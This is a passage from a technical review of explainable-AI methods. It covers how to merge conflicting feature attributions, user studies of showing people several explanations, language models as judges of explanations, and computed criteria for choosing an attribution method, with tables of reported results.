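Voting rules can recover a true ranking if each method reports a noisy version of it and the probability of an error falls exponentially with its size. Xu and colleagues couldn't check this condition directly because the true ranking is unknown, so they merged the top few explanations, measured how far each was from the merged ranking, and tested whether the distances followed the expected distribution. They kept the smallest number of explanations that passed. The scores below come from masking the chosen patches, and lower is better.

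| Explanation of ResNet-18 | ImageNet, fidelity | ImageNet, consistency | Skin lesions, fidelity | Skin lesions, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Plain average of all ten | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Borda count, all ten | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Borda count, filtered | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion, all ten | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
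| Reciprocal rank fusion, filtered | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Filtering improved the results in all four columns, and the filtered votes beat the best single method in three of them. The best single method did better on ImageNet consistency, so the paper's claim of a reliable improvement is too strong.

It is also unclear why filtering helps. The filter starts with the top explanations, so some of the gain may come from leaving out weak methods, whether or not the rest fit the noise model. A fair control would merge the same number of top explanations without the test. Because the test measures distances from the merged ranking, it can't detect a bias that the explanations share. For example, the attributions (0.5, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.7) are both close to their mean, but all three would be far from a correct attribution of (1, 0).

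Xu and colleagues also trained models on separate parts of the data to make the models' explanations more independent, but this made no meaningful difference. The result doesn't show that dependence between methods is harmless, because a fault in a method's formula would affect its explanations of every model.

### Weighting methods by how much they agree

Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues (2023), in *AGREE*, convert scores to ranks and give more weight to methods that agree with the others. Their preferred measure of agreement looks at neighbouring cases. If two cases have similar explanations under one method, it checks whether they also have similar explanations under the other. (The weighting formula, as printed, cancels the weights and leaves a plain average, so anyone implementing it should check the code.)

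They merged five methods on eight small datasets and used the merged scores to weight the features in a nearest-neighbour predictor, which classifies a case from the five most similar ones. For explanations of single predictions, AGREE matched or beat a plain average of ranks on seven of the eight datasets. But it never beat the best single method, and it beat unweighted features on only two datasets. Some of the differences are tiny. On the Wine dataset, AGREE scored 0.83 and the plain average 0.78, but all the scores are multiples of 1/18, which suggests 18 test cases, so the difference would be a single case. Features also score better in this test if they help predict the real outcome, and those may not be the features the explained network uses.

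Weighting methods by agreement has a more basic problem, because near-duplicate methods raise each other's weight. Suppose two methods always agree perfectly and a third has an agreement of only 0.2 with each of them. AGREE's confidence formula gives the third method 24% of the total weight, less than the third it would get under equal weighting, although it is the only independent check on the other two. Pirie's later version weights methods by robustness instead, and performed about as well as a plain mean.

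### Fitting the weights to a test

Decker and colleagues replace the unknown true explanation with a test they can run. To measure faithfulness, they blur a random fifth of an image, add up the scores in the blurred area and compare the total with the change in the model's output. They use the average squared difference, called infidelity, as the error. The error decomposition holds for this kind of test too, and a standard optimisation program can find the weights with the lowest error for each image. Since the program can give all the weight to one method, the combination's error can't be higher than that of the best single method on the samples used for fitting.

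They fitted the weights on 50 random alterations per image and evaluated them on 200 new ones, for 500 ImageNet images and seven methods. These are the infidelity scores, where lower is better:

| Image classifier | Best single method | Plain average | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.604 | 2.661 | 2.390 |
| ResNet18 | 2.916 | 2.928 | 2.595 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.443 |
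| DeiT | 0.385 | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| SwinT | 0.367 | 0.377 | 0.335 |

The plain average was less faithful than the best single method on all five classifiers and less robust on four of five. A weighted average, with weights fitted to the criterion being measured, beat the best single method in all ten comparisons. This is the strongest evidence that merging can do better than the best single method, and the gains in faithfulness also appeared on four other datasets.

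Han and colleagues' work suggests that the advantage depends partly on the test. The weights fitted for faithfulness still did well when the researchers replaced pixels with zeros instead of blurring them. But on a test that removes the highest-scoring pixels first, their mean score was worse than those of two single methods and the plain average. Weights fitted for robustness did best on that test, though robustness alone is a poor goal, since an explanation that stays the same for every input is perfectly robust.

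Most of the benefit came from the first few methods. In a smaller trial on ResNet18, infidelity fell from 2.69 with two methods to 2.46 with three, but only to 2.43 with seven. Merging three gradient-based methods gave an infidelity of 2.82, merging three perturbation-based methods gave 2.92, and merging all six gave 2.76. Decker and colleagues recommend a diverse set because the merged explanation would inherit any weakness that all the methods share. Fitting takes around a second per image for faithfulness and 8 to 37 seconds for robustness.

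The fitted weights varied greatly from image to image, often across almost the whole range from 0 to 1. Decker and colleagues take this as evidence that no single method can explain every prediction. Some of the variation may be weaker evidence, because shifting weight between two methods with nearly identical scores hardly changes the result. The program gave no weight to methods that had clearly failed, so merging in practice included some selection.

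### Training the model so that methods agree

Another approach changes the model instead of the explanations. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, introduce PEAR, which adds a penalty for disagreement between two explanation methods to the usual penalty for wrong predictions:

total loss = (1 − λ) × prediction loss + λ × disagreement

A larger λ puts more emphasis on agreement. The disagreement term compares both the scores and their ranks. The researchers trained small neural networks on three tabular datasets, with the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients as the two explanation methods.

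On California housing data, the share of feature pairs that these two methods put in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. It also rose from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in the training. On a dataset about electricity, increasing agreement lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. The networks remained more accurate than linear models on all three datasets, so a team would still have a reason to use them instead of a linear model.

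To check that the explanations hadn't become meaningless, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features to the data. On the electricity data, at least one random feature appeared in LIME's top five in 11.8% of cases after normal training and 9.1% after training for agreement. Random rankings would have included one in over 98% of cases. The explanations were therefore not meaningless, but this check doesn't test whether the methods rank the real features correctly.

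When a model has been trained to make explanation methods agree, their agreement is poor evidence that the explanations are right. Agreement normally counts as evidence because methods are less likely to agree when they are wrong, but PEAR rewards agreement whether the explanations are right or wrong. Schwarzschild and colleagues accept that consensus doesn't in itself make a model more interpretable, but they see a practical benefit in making the choice of method matter less.

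PEAR could still be useful if it produces models that are easier to explain. Networks trained with PEAR did become closer to linear. But penalising large weights, which also made networks more linear, hardly improved agreement. In the 2a + b example, the gradient and Integrated Gradients rank the two features in opposite orders, so linearity may not be enough. PEAR also can't help an auditor explain a model already in use, because retraining would produce a different model.

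### Merging explanations across many models

The explanations can also come from different models. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) averages attributions from a nearest-neighbour model, a random forest and a neural network, partly so that those with opposite signs cancel out. Like Caraker and colleagues' averages, the result may not describe any one of the models.

*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) uses language models to generate and merge a set of explanations, by analogy with a Rashomon set of equally good models. In its system, RashomonLLM, one agent writes an explanation of the patterns in a table of data, a second makes predictions using only those patterns, and a third reviews the errors and revises the first agent's instructions. The system does many runs from differently worded prompts and hides a random 20% of the features in each round. Another module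 then splits the explanations into single claims, such as "high balance raises churn risk when tenure is low", and keeps those that appear in more than half of the explanations.

Claims can include conditions that averaging scores would lose, and they also have to be useful for prediction. In a demonstration with simulated credit scores, GPT-4o's typical error was 5.97 with no explanation, 3.36 with a slightly wrong one and 0.81 with the correct one. RashomonLLM outperformed existing methods on both accuracy and explanation quality in predicting which bank customers leave, how long transplant patients survive and what live-streaming viewers click on.

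However, Li uses "faithfulness" to mean closeness to the true relationships in the data, so RashomonLLM can't replace SHAP or LIME for someone who needs to know why a lender's existing model refused a loan. Majority voting also relies on the runs making different mistakes, but they all use the same language model and data. Voting may also discard complicated patterns, because fewer rounds include all the features involved. A round that hides a fifth of the features includes both features of a two-way interaction about 64% of the time, but all four features of a four-way interaction only about 41%.

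### Merging or showing the disagreement

Merging rankings can hide the disagreement most worth investigating. In a credit-risk model studied in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but LIME's first feature, owning a home outright, was eleventh under SHAP. SHAP's first feature was third under LIME. Averaging the ranks would place home ownership at 6, which neither method supports. The system passes only the top four features to a language model that writes the explanation, so the explanation could omit home ownership. An analyst who saw both rankings could change that feature in the credit-risk model's input and check how the prediction responds.

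Some merging schemes are designed to give less weight to features that the methods disagree about. Rieger and Hansen's second scheme does this by dividing each feature's average score by the spread of its scores. In Herbinger and colleagues' worked example, the spread in X₁'s scores was the clue that X₁ acts through an interaction, and this scheme would rank X₁ lower because of that spread.

*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) criticizes AGREE and PEAR for assuming that consensus is always desirable and achievable. It accepts that methods may measure different things, but adds that in a clinic their results must still lead to usable guidance. A doctor can't act on conflicting rankings. The paper proposes looking, before deployment, for types of model whose explanations are stable across several methods.

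Some methods summarize several explanations without inventing a compromise. Pirie and colleagues describe a display that colours a feature green if LIME and another method give it the same sign, and red if they don't. Thackshanaramana mentions the consensus partial order, a proposal for handling conflicting attributions from a Rashomon set. It ranks one feature above another only where the explanations support that ranking, and leaves other pairs unranked. Applied to the gradient and Gradient × Input on 2a + b, it would leave a and b unranked, whereas the average attribution, (2, 3), would put b first.

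## Experiments with people who see one or several explanations

A developer can show people several explanations to compare instead of merging them into one. Researchers have tested whether this helps people predict a model's output, catch its mistakes or make better decisions. Participants usually liked the extra explanations and felt more confident, but there is little evidence that they did better at these tasks.

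### Several explanations at once

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) compared four methods with a combination of all four. The methods were LIME, Anchor (if-then rules that usually hold near the input), Prototype (the most similar known case) and Decision Boundary (a series of changes that reverses the prediction). They asked 32 undergraduates to predict a neural network's outputs after studying examples of its predictions, then again after studying the same examples with explanations. One of the two networks classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned over $50,000.

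The table shows the change in participants' accuracy in percentage points, with 95% margins of error. The last two columns split the same answers by whether participants predicted outputs for new inputs or for edited versions of inputs whose explanations they had seen.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | New inputs | Edited inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
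| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| All four together | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Participants rated the combination among the best explanations, but it didn't clearly help them. Only two of the 20 changes are statistically significant, and about one would be expected to be significant by chance. The experiment was small, with 39 tests spread over ten pairings of dataset and explanation. Three of the combination's four results are compatible with a true benefit of ten points.

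Boidot, Augereau and colleagues (2023), in *Benefits of using multiple post-hoc explanations for Machine Learning*, gave people surrogate rules, LIME and nearest neighbours (the most similar past cases) to explain a random forest. The task was to predict the winners of matches in the video game League of Legends. According to the researchers' poster, *Benefits of using multiple (local) post-hoc explanation for Machine Learning* (2023), the explanations did not affect accuracy, even in combination. The researchers suggest that the benefits are more subjective, since people used explanations according to their own preferences and how difficult a match seemed. *Limits of XAI application-grounded evaluation* reports a pilot experiment with SHAP on an e-sports task, where explanations also did not help as its researchers had expected.

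These results make sense because people who already know the model's prediction become more accurate mainly by learning from the explanation when to overrule it. A faithful explanation of why a model favours one team may not reveal that the model is wrong.

### A sequence of explanations

In *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis*, Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020) argue that each method covers only one aspect of a model, so it is a mistake to ask which is best. They propose a sequence of explanations, each addressing a question raised by the one before. For example, an attribution might show that a patient's creatinine level strongly influenced a prediction. A ceteris paribus plot, which varies one feature and holds the others fixed, then shows what the model would have predicted for that patient at other creatinine levels. A partial dependence plot shows how the model's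 average prediction changes with creatinine.

To test the idea, they asked 30 data-science practitioners to check a random forest that predicted kidney injury in hospital patients with COVID-19. For each of 12 patients, participants judged three times whether the prediction was correct. The first screen showed a Break-down explanation, which is like SHAP but uses only one order of the features. The second added a ceteris paribus plot for the top feature, and the third added Shapley values and another ceteris paribus plot.

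Between the first and last screens, the share of correct answers rose from 52.2% to 65.8%, and the share of "definitely" answers from 23.1% to 35.3%. "I don't know" fell from 12.8% to 5.2%. Since "I don't know" counted as incorrect, some of the gain came from fewer people choosing it. Among those who answered yes or no, the share who were correct rose from about 60% to 69%.

This is the most favourable result for using several explanations, but the experiment had no control group. Participants might also have improved by looking at the same Break-down explanation three times. The choice of patients probably contributed to the result too. Three experts had judged 24 patients using all the explanations, and the researchers kept the 12 on whom the experts agreed most. That would tend to exclude patients for whom the full set of explanations was confusing.

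The model was also wrong for half of the chosen patients, although its accuracy on the hospital's data was 90%. Someone who always trusted it would have been right 50% of the time in the experiment but 90% of the time in the hospital.

### Two experiments on fraud detection

The proportion of difficult cases matters even more in two experiments on credit card fraud. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), three professional analysts reviewed online purchases that were hard for a retailer's model to classify. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data with the model's risk score, and finally both with an explanation from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter (another method for tree ensembles).

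*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the same analysts in a more realistic setting. Fraud made up 15% of the transactions, as in practice, rather than 50%. Analysts could now pass suspicious transactions to a senior colleague instead of accepting or declining them. Each condition had 500 transactions, up from 200 or 300. Two new conditions used fake explanations, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp.

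The main measure also changed from accuracy to the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. Missing a fraudulent transaction cost three times its value, and declining a legitimate purchase cost 0.8 times its value.

| What analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per decision, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Seconds per decision, 2022 | Decisions analysts felt sure of, 2022 |
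|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 | 12% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 | 24% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 | 27% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 | 33% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 | 36% |
| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 | – |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 | – |

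Neither the 2021 experiment nor the 2022 one found a significant difference in accuracy between the score alone and the score with any explanation, so their results conflict less than they appear to. In 2021, the score seemed to make analysts less accurate, and explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy. In 2022, analysts were more accurate with the score, and adding explanations slowed them down without improving their decisions.

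The share of fraud in the sample partly explains the conflict. Jesus and colleagues reported how often analysts caught fraud and how often they declined legitimate purchases, so one can recalculate accuracy for a sample with 15% fraud. It would be 77% with data only, 72% with the score and 78–80% with explanations. Data alone was the most accurate condition in 2021, but all three explanation methods would have been more accurate if fraud had occurred in the sample at its real rate.

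But the score would still have lowered accuracy, so something else must explain why it raised accuracy in 2022. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts expected the usual amount of fraud and judged poorly when half the transactions were fraudulent. Chance is another possibility, since the 2021 drop was only borderline significant (p = 0.08).

Accuracy is also a misleading measure when fraud is rare. An analyst who accepted every transaction in 2022 would have been 85% accurate, better than the analysts in any condition. But if fraudulent and legitimate purchases were worth about the same on average, this analyst would have lost about 13% of possible revenue, more than the analysts in any condition. Analysts were the most accurate and the most confident with LIME, but they also lost the most revenue with it. Those differences in accuracy and revenue could be due to chance, but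 they show that the choice of measure can change which method ranks first.

In the second experiment, analysts could tell the fake explanations from the real ones, since they felt less confident with the fake ones and rated the information as much poorer. Yet their decisions were about as good. Having something extra to read may therefore account for much of the slowdown. The order of the conditions may also matter. SHAP came first and the fake explanations last, and by then the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations.

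Neither experiment could identify the best method. Jesus and colleagues planned theirs to detect differences of 15 percentage points, but SHAP and TreeInterpreter were only three points apart. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small at the usual 5% significance level, they would have needed about 3,700 transactions per method. A team that wants to choose a method this way would need far more cases, or methods that differ far more in their effects.

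### Overload and over-reliance

Additional explanations also take time to read. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), 306 people judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with advice from a model that was right 70% of the time. Participants who received only the advice spent an average of 22 minutes on the study. Those with a dashboard of five explanation methods spent 34 minutes, and those who could ask a GPT-4 assistant about the same methods spent 62. Across all conditions, 64.5% of final decisions were correct, so participants would have done better by always following the advice.

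Of the 21 participants in Baniecki and colleagues' study who commented on drawbacks, 15 mentioned the mental effort and seven feared losing sight of the most important factors. Letting people control how much information they see may help. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), where participants explored explanations of image classifiers, twelve found counterfactuals overwhelming because editing an image could change several parts of the explanation at once. Filters caused less trouble, and participants used them to hide information or add it gradually.

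*Dissenting Explanations* (2023) studied over-reliance, which means accepting a model's advice when it is wrong. Participants had to identify deceptive reviews. An explanation that supported the model's prediction did not significantly help, but adding one that argued against the prediction reduced over-reliance. The experiment covered only one task, with reviews that were difficult for the model to classify.

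*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar result for answers from language models. Explanations that gave reasons both for and against an answer led to the best performance and the least false trust. People who were unsure whether they could solve a problem were most likely to accept a wrong answer when they saw a short account of how the model had reached it.

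These experiments support showing people an argument for the opposite answer, which running several attribution methods does not provide. SHAP and LIME may give different reasons for refusing a loan, but both explain the refusal. Seeing two sets of reasons could even make the refusal more convincing.

### Preference, trust and correct decisions

An experiment can measure whether people like an explanation, trust the model or decide correctly, and these measures often give different results. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, ratings of explanations didn't predict how much the explanations helped. The analysts in Jesus and colleagues' study answered most positively about the usefulness of TreeInterpreter, although they were slightly less accurate with it than with SHAP or LIME. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) note in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable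 AI in Healthcare* that most evaluations focus on understanding, trust and performance.

Trust is a particularly poor basis for choosing between methods, because almost any explanation may increase it. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people answered a trust questionnaire before and after seeing explanations as pictures, rules or ordinary language. Trust increased with all three formats, with no significant difference between them (p = 0.26).

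People's stated trust also only roughly predicts what they do. Sun found that stated reliance on an AI system accounted for 18% of the variation in how often people followed its advice. People who used the explanations more tended to report relying on the system more, while those who consulted the underlying evidence tended to report relying on it less. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

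Some researchers measure reliance by watching what people do. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), only counterfactuals that gave a range of values, instead of a single value, significantly increased reliance compared with no explanation. The effect disappeared when the researchers hid key features.

Greater reliance is useful only when the advice is good. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports separately on cases where the model was right. In those cases, counterfactuals increased reliance and reduced mental effort, while example-based explanations that looked nearly identical had no measurable effect. Feature-based explanations did not improve accuracy over the other forms of AI help. This is modest evidence that the type of explanation matters, but it doesn't show that people benefit from seeing several types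 together.

### Language models as judges

*XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 rather than people to rate explanations, because experiments with people are slow and expensive. The model scored five methods on eight qualities, each time in the role of a developer, data scientist, manager or end user. SHAP got the highest ratings for faithfulness, permutation importance for simplicity, and the counterfactual method DiCE for actionability (how much an explanation helps someone take the right next step).

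The researchers then asked 48 people to rate explanations of predictions about whether a customer would leave a phone company. The average human and GPT-5.4 ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69, but this overstates how well they agreed about the explanations. The correlation covers 32 pairs of ratings, one for each of four explanations on each of eight qualities. It could be high just because people and GPT-5.4 both rate explanations higher for clarity than for actionability, even if they disagree about which explanation is best.

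For individual qualities, the correlation ranged from 1 for simplicity and transparency to −0.89 for actionability, where the two rankings were almost reversed. With only four explanations to rank, none of these figures is reliable. All four came from SHAP or DiCE and concerned a single customer, so the comparison provides no evidence about how people would rate the other three methods.

Another problem is that the faithfulness ratings may largely reflect what GPT-5.4 had learned about each method's reputation. GPT-5.4 could not run the model it was judging, but its instructions named the explanation method, and the method accounted for 87% of the variation in the ratings. For SHAP and LIME, the ratings had almost no correlation (−0.13) with a test that removes the most important features and measures the change in output.

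Ratings also depend on which model is the judge. For overall interpretability, GPT-5.4's ratings correlated with Claude Opus 4.7's at 0.67, but Claude's did not correlate with Mistral Small 4's.

Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues recommend using language models to screen explanations before testing them on people, not to replace those tests. Even if the models' ratings matched people's perfectly, they would not measure whether an explanation improves decisions.

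## Procedures for choosing an explanation method for a task

Even the fraud-detection experiments, with hundreds of transactions per condition, didn't show which explanation method was best, and few teams can run experiments that large. Most procedures for choosing a method therefore rely on scores that a computer can calculate. A team picks some criteria, scores each candidate method on them and keeps the one that does best. The result depends heavily on which criteria the team picks and how it measures them.

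### Five computed criteria

Most faithfulness tests remove features and track the model's output. A deletion test removes features in order from the highest score to the lowest, replacing each with a baseline value. An insertion test starts with every feature removed and restores them in the same order. Both tests plot the output after each step and measure the area under the curve. For the model 2a + b at a = 1, b = 5, with a baseline of zero, deleting b first takes the output from 7 to 2 to 0, which gives an area of 5.5. Deleting a first takes it from 7 to 5 to 0 and gives 8.5. A small area is better in a deletion test because it means the features with the most effect were removed first, while a large area is better in an insertion test.

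Robustness tests add a little noise to the input and measure how much the explanation changes. Some take the average change, others the largest change relative to the size of the noise.

Randomisation tests randomise the model's weights, usually layer by layer, and compare the explanations before and after. If an explanation stays the same after the network has lost what it learned, it can't be describing what the network learned. A related test compares the explanation for the predicted class with the explanation for another class, and the two should differ.

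Complexity is how widely an explanation spreads its scores across features. One measure of it, the Gini index, is 0 when all features have equal scores and approaches 1 when a single feature has nearly all of the total. Localisation is the share of the top-scoring features that lie in the region experts expect the model to use. It mostly measures plausibility, since the model may have learned to use other features.

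A worthless explanation can get a perfect score on any of the last four criteria. A map that is identical for every input is perfectly robust, and a map of new random noise each time passes a randomisation test. Giving all the attribution to one arbitrary pixel minimises complexity, and always highlighting the expected region maximises localisation.

Faithfulness is harder to fake, but testing it by removing features can create inputs unlike any the model has seen, and the output may change for that reason alone. When Saifullah and colleagues compared methods on document models in DocXEval, they tried several replacement values for each kind of input and kept the one that reduced the model's performance least. They reasoned that all the replacements remove information, so any extra drop in performance probably occurs because the input is unfamiliar. But a replacement that leaves some of the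 information in place would also reduce performance only a little.

### A ranking for climate models

Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues propose a three-step procedure in *Finding the right XAI method* and apply it to two neural networks. The networks had to identify which decade between 1920 and 2080 a simulated global temperature map came from. One was fully connected, and the other was convolutional, meaning it scans the map through a small window. Their accuracy was similar (67% and 71%).

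Four of the candidate methods measure sensitivity: the gradient, SmoothGrad, and its relatives NoiseGrad and FusionGrad, which add noise to the network's weights. The others, which measure contributions, were Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP and three versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the output backwards through the network and divides it among the neurons of each layer. LRP-z counts both positive and negative contributions, LRP-αβ as used here counts only positive ones, and LRP-composite uses different rules in different layers.

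The team first decides which criteria matter for the task. Bommer and colleagues wanted explanations that were stable across simulation runs, concise, faithful and responsive to the network's weights. They considered localisation less important when nobody can say in advance which region of the input the network should rely on.

The second step is to score each method and compare it with a random explanation. If q is the method's score and r the random explanation's, the skill score is

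(q − r) / (1 − r) when the best possible value is 1, and 1 − q/r when it is 0.

A skill of 0 is no better than random, and 1 is perfect. For example, if a method's deletion curve has an area of 0.3 and a random explanation's has 0.6, the method's skill is 0.5. These are the main results, averaged over samples of 50 maps:

| Criterion | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
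| Robustness | All methods between 0.85 and 0.93 | Lower and more varied, with LRP-composite best |
| Faithfulness | Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and LRP-z best, at up to 0.6 | Contribution methods ahead again, except LRP-composite |
| Complexity | Contribution methods slightly ahead | Contribution methods slightly ahead, except LRP-αβ |
| Localisation | Low for all, with LRP-αβ best | Low for all, with FusionGrad best and LRP-αβ second worst |
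| Weight randomisation | Sensitivity methods ahead | Sensitivity methods ahead |

In the third step, the team compares the methods' skill scores or ranks and chooses a method. For the fully connected network, Bommer and colleagues chose LRP-z. Because LRP-z did less well on weight randomisation, they also recommended running SmoothGrad, which did well on it.

The robustness scores are high partly because the researchers drew a new random baseline explanation for every noisy copy of the map, which made the baseline about as unstable as an explanation can be. The localisation scores are low partly because of arithmetic. The expected region, in the North Atlantic, covers about 4% of the map, but one of the two measures looked at the top 10% of pixels. Even an explanation that ranked the whole region first would have only about 43% of those pixels inside it, for a skill of roughly 0.40. The highest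 skill on this measure, 0.33, is therefore much closer to the maximum than it seems. On the fully connected network, however, the methods also did poorly on the second measure, which has no such ceiling.

Bommer and colleagues acknowledge that the contribution methods score highest on faithfulness largely because the tests replace pixels and so measure contributions. The choice between the highest-scoring methods may also matter little, because LRP-z is in theory equivalent to Gradient × Input on this network.

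LRP-αβ fell from best to second worst on localisation when the network changed, although the data and task stayed the same. A ranking from one model is therefore a poor basis for choosing a method for another, and a team should score the methods again when it replaces its model.

### DocXEval's rankings for documents

DocXEval tests 13 methods on four models that classify documents, label the words in them or answer questions about them. Saifullah and colleagues used eight datasets and 17 measures. They ranked the methods for each combination of model and dataset, then averaged the ranks.

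| Criterion | Highest-ranked methods |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Occlusion, raw attention, feature ablation, Integrated Gradients |
| Complexity | LIME, raw attention, occlusion, feature ablation |
| Robustness | Attention rollout, raw attention, Integrated Gradients, occlusion |
| Axioms, such as completeness | LIME, Integrated Gradients, raw attention, occlusion |

Feature ablation replaces one word or image patch at a time, while occlusion slides a window over several. Occlusion, raw attention and Integrated Gradients did best overall. After also looking at individual explanations, the researchers judged occlusion the most reliable, because Integrated Gradients often spread importance over the whole document and raw attention can't score every kind of input.

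They also tested whether the differences in rank were larger than chance would produce. For each measure, they used a Friedman test to check whether the 13 methods could all be equally good. If that was unlikely, they compared the methods in pairs. At the usual 5% level, about four of the 78 pairs would seem to differ by chance alone, so the researchers used a correction that requires stronger evidence when there are many comparisons.

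Many of the differences in rank were not significant. Kernel SHAP, for instance, ranked above Integrated Gradients on completeness, but not significantly so. On sparseness, most methods were indistinguishable despite widely separated ranks. A team that picks the top method from a table of average ranks may therefore be picking at random from a large group of indistinguishable methods. The researchers advise testing on several models and datasets before preferring one method to another.

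Occlusion may lead in faithfulness partly because Han and colleagues found that methods score better on tests that resemble them, and nearly all the faithfulness measures replaced features with the same baseline values that the explanation methods used. This can't be the whole explanation, because raw attention also ranked near the top and doesn't replace any features.

Gradient × Input was among the most faithful methods for the climate networks but among the lowest-ranked on most of DocXEval's measures. Kernel SHAP also did poorly on most of those measures. It had only 200 samples per explanation to estimate the scores of hundreds of features, so the result might have been different for a model with ten features.

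The top-scoring methods still disagreed with one another. On one collection of scanned documents, raw attention indicated that a model relied mainly on the page image, which held up to 80% of the features that raw attention ranked as most important. Integrated Gradients indicated that the model relied mainly on the text. An engineer deciding whether to drop the image input could reach opposite conclusions depending on which of these two methods they used, even though both were among the three best.

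### How the weights choose the winner

Once a team has scores on several criteria, it has to combine them. Suppose method A scores 0.9 on faithfulness and 0.4 on robustness, and method B scores 0.6 and 0.8.

| Weight on faithfulness | Weight on robustness | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.74 |

The top-scoring method changes when the weight on faithfulness passes 4/7, or about 0.57. The team can't work out the right weight from the scores, so it has to base the weight on the task, and it should write down its reason before seeing the results. Otherwise, anyone who prefers A can find weights that favour it.

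Ranking the methods on each criterion doesn't avoid the problem, because ranks ignore the size of the differences between scores. On the fully connected climate network, the robustness scores of all the methods were within 0.08 of each other, so robustness would hardly affect a choice based on a weighted average of scores. In an average of ranks, the same 0.08 separates first place from last and could decide which method is chosen.

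Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, describes a way to choose among counterfactuals from several methods without asking the user to weight the criteria. The procedure first discards every counterfactual that another one matches or beats on all the criteria. It then picks the remaining counterfactual closest to an ideal point, an imaginary option that combines the best value on each criterion.

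The first step discards neither method A nor method B. The ideal point is (0.9, 0.8), which is 0.4 away from A and 0.3 away from B, so B is the better choice by this measure. But this calculation gives a point of faithfulness the same weight as a point of robustness. If the team first rescaled each criterion to run from the worst candidate to the best, A and B would tie. The first step is still useful because it removes options that no choice of weights could justify.

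### When measures of faithfulness conflict

Giving all the weight to faithfulness would not settle the choice either. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that three common measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One is infidelity, which Decker and colleagues minimised when merging explanations. The others are sufficiency, which keeps only the features an explanation names and checks whether the model's output stays about the same, and comprehensiveness, which removes those features and checks whether the output falls.

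Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict. Suppose a credit model gives 0.6 to anyone with a high income or high savings, and adds 0.4 for a record without defaults. An applicant who has all three gets a score of 1. One explanation names only the income and another only the clean record. Income is the better explanation by sufficiency, because it would give 0.6 alone and the record would give 0.4. But removing the income changes nothing, because the applicant still gets 0.6 for the savings, while removing the record lowers the score by 0.4. The record is therefore better by comprehensiveness. Both results are correct, and they conflict because income and savings can substitute for each other.

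Such conflicts also occur in practice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites experiments by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method ranked highest by one faithfulness measure was often ranked lowest by another. According to *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), the baseline, which is the value a test substitutes for a removed feature, also significantly affects the result.

More encouragingly, five of DocXEval's faithfulness measures correlated strongly. But *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) finds that measures with similar mechanisms tend to rank methods alike, and warns that a team using only a few similar measures may make a biased selection. Agreement between measures, like agreement between explanation methods, may therefore only show that they work in similar ways.

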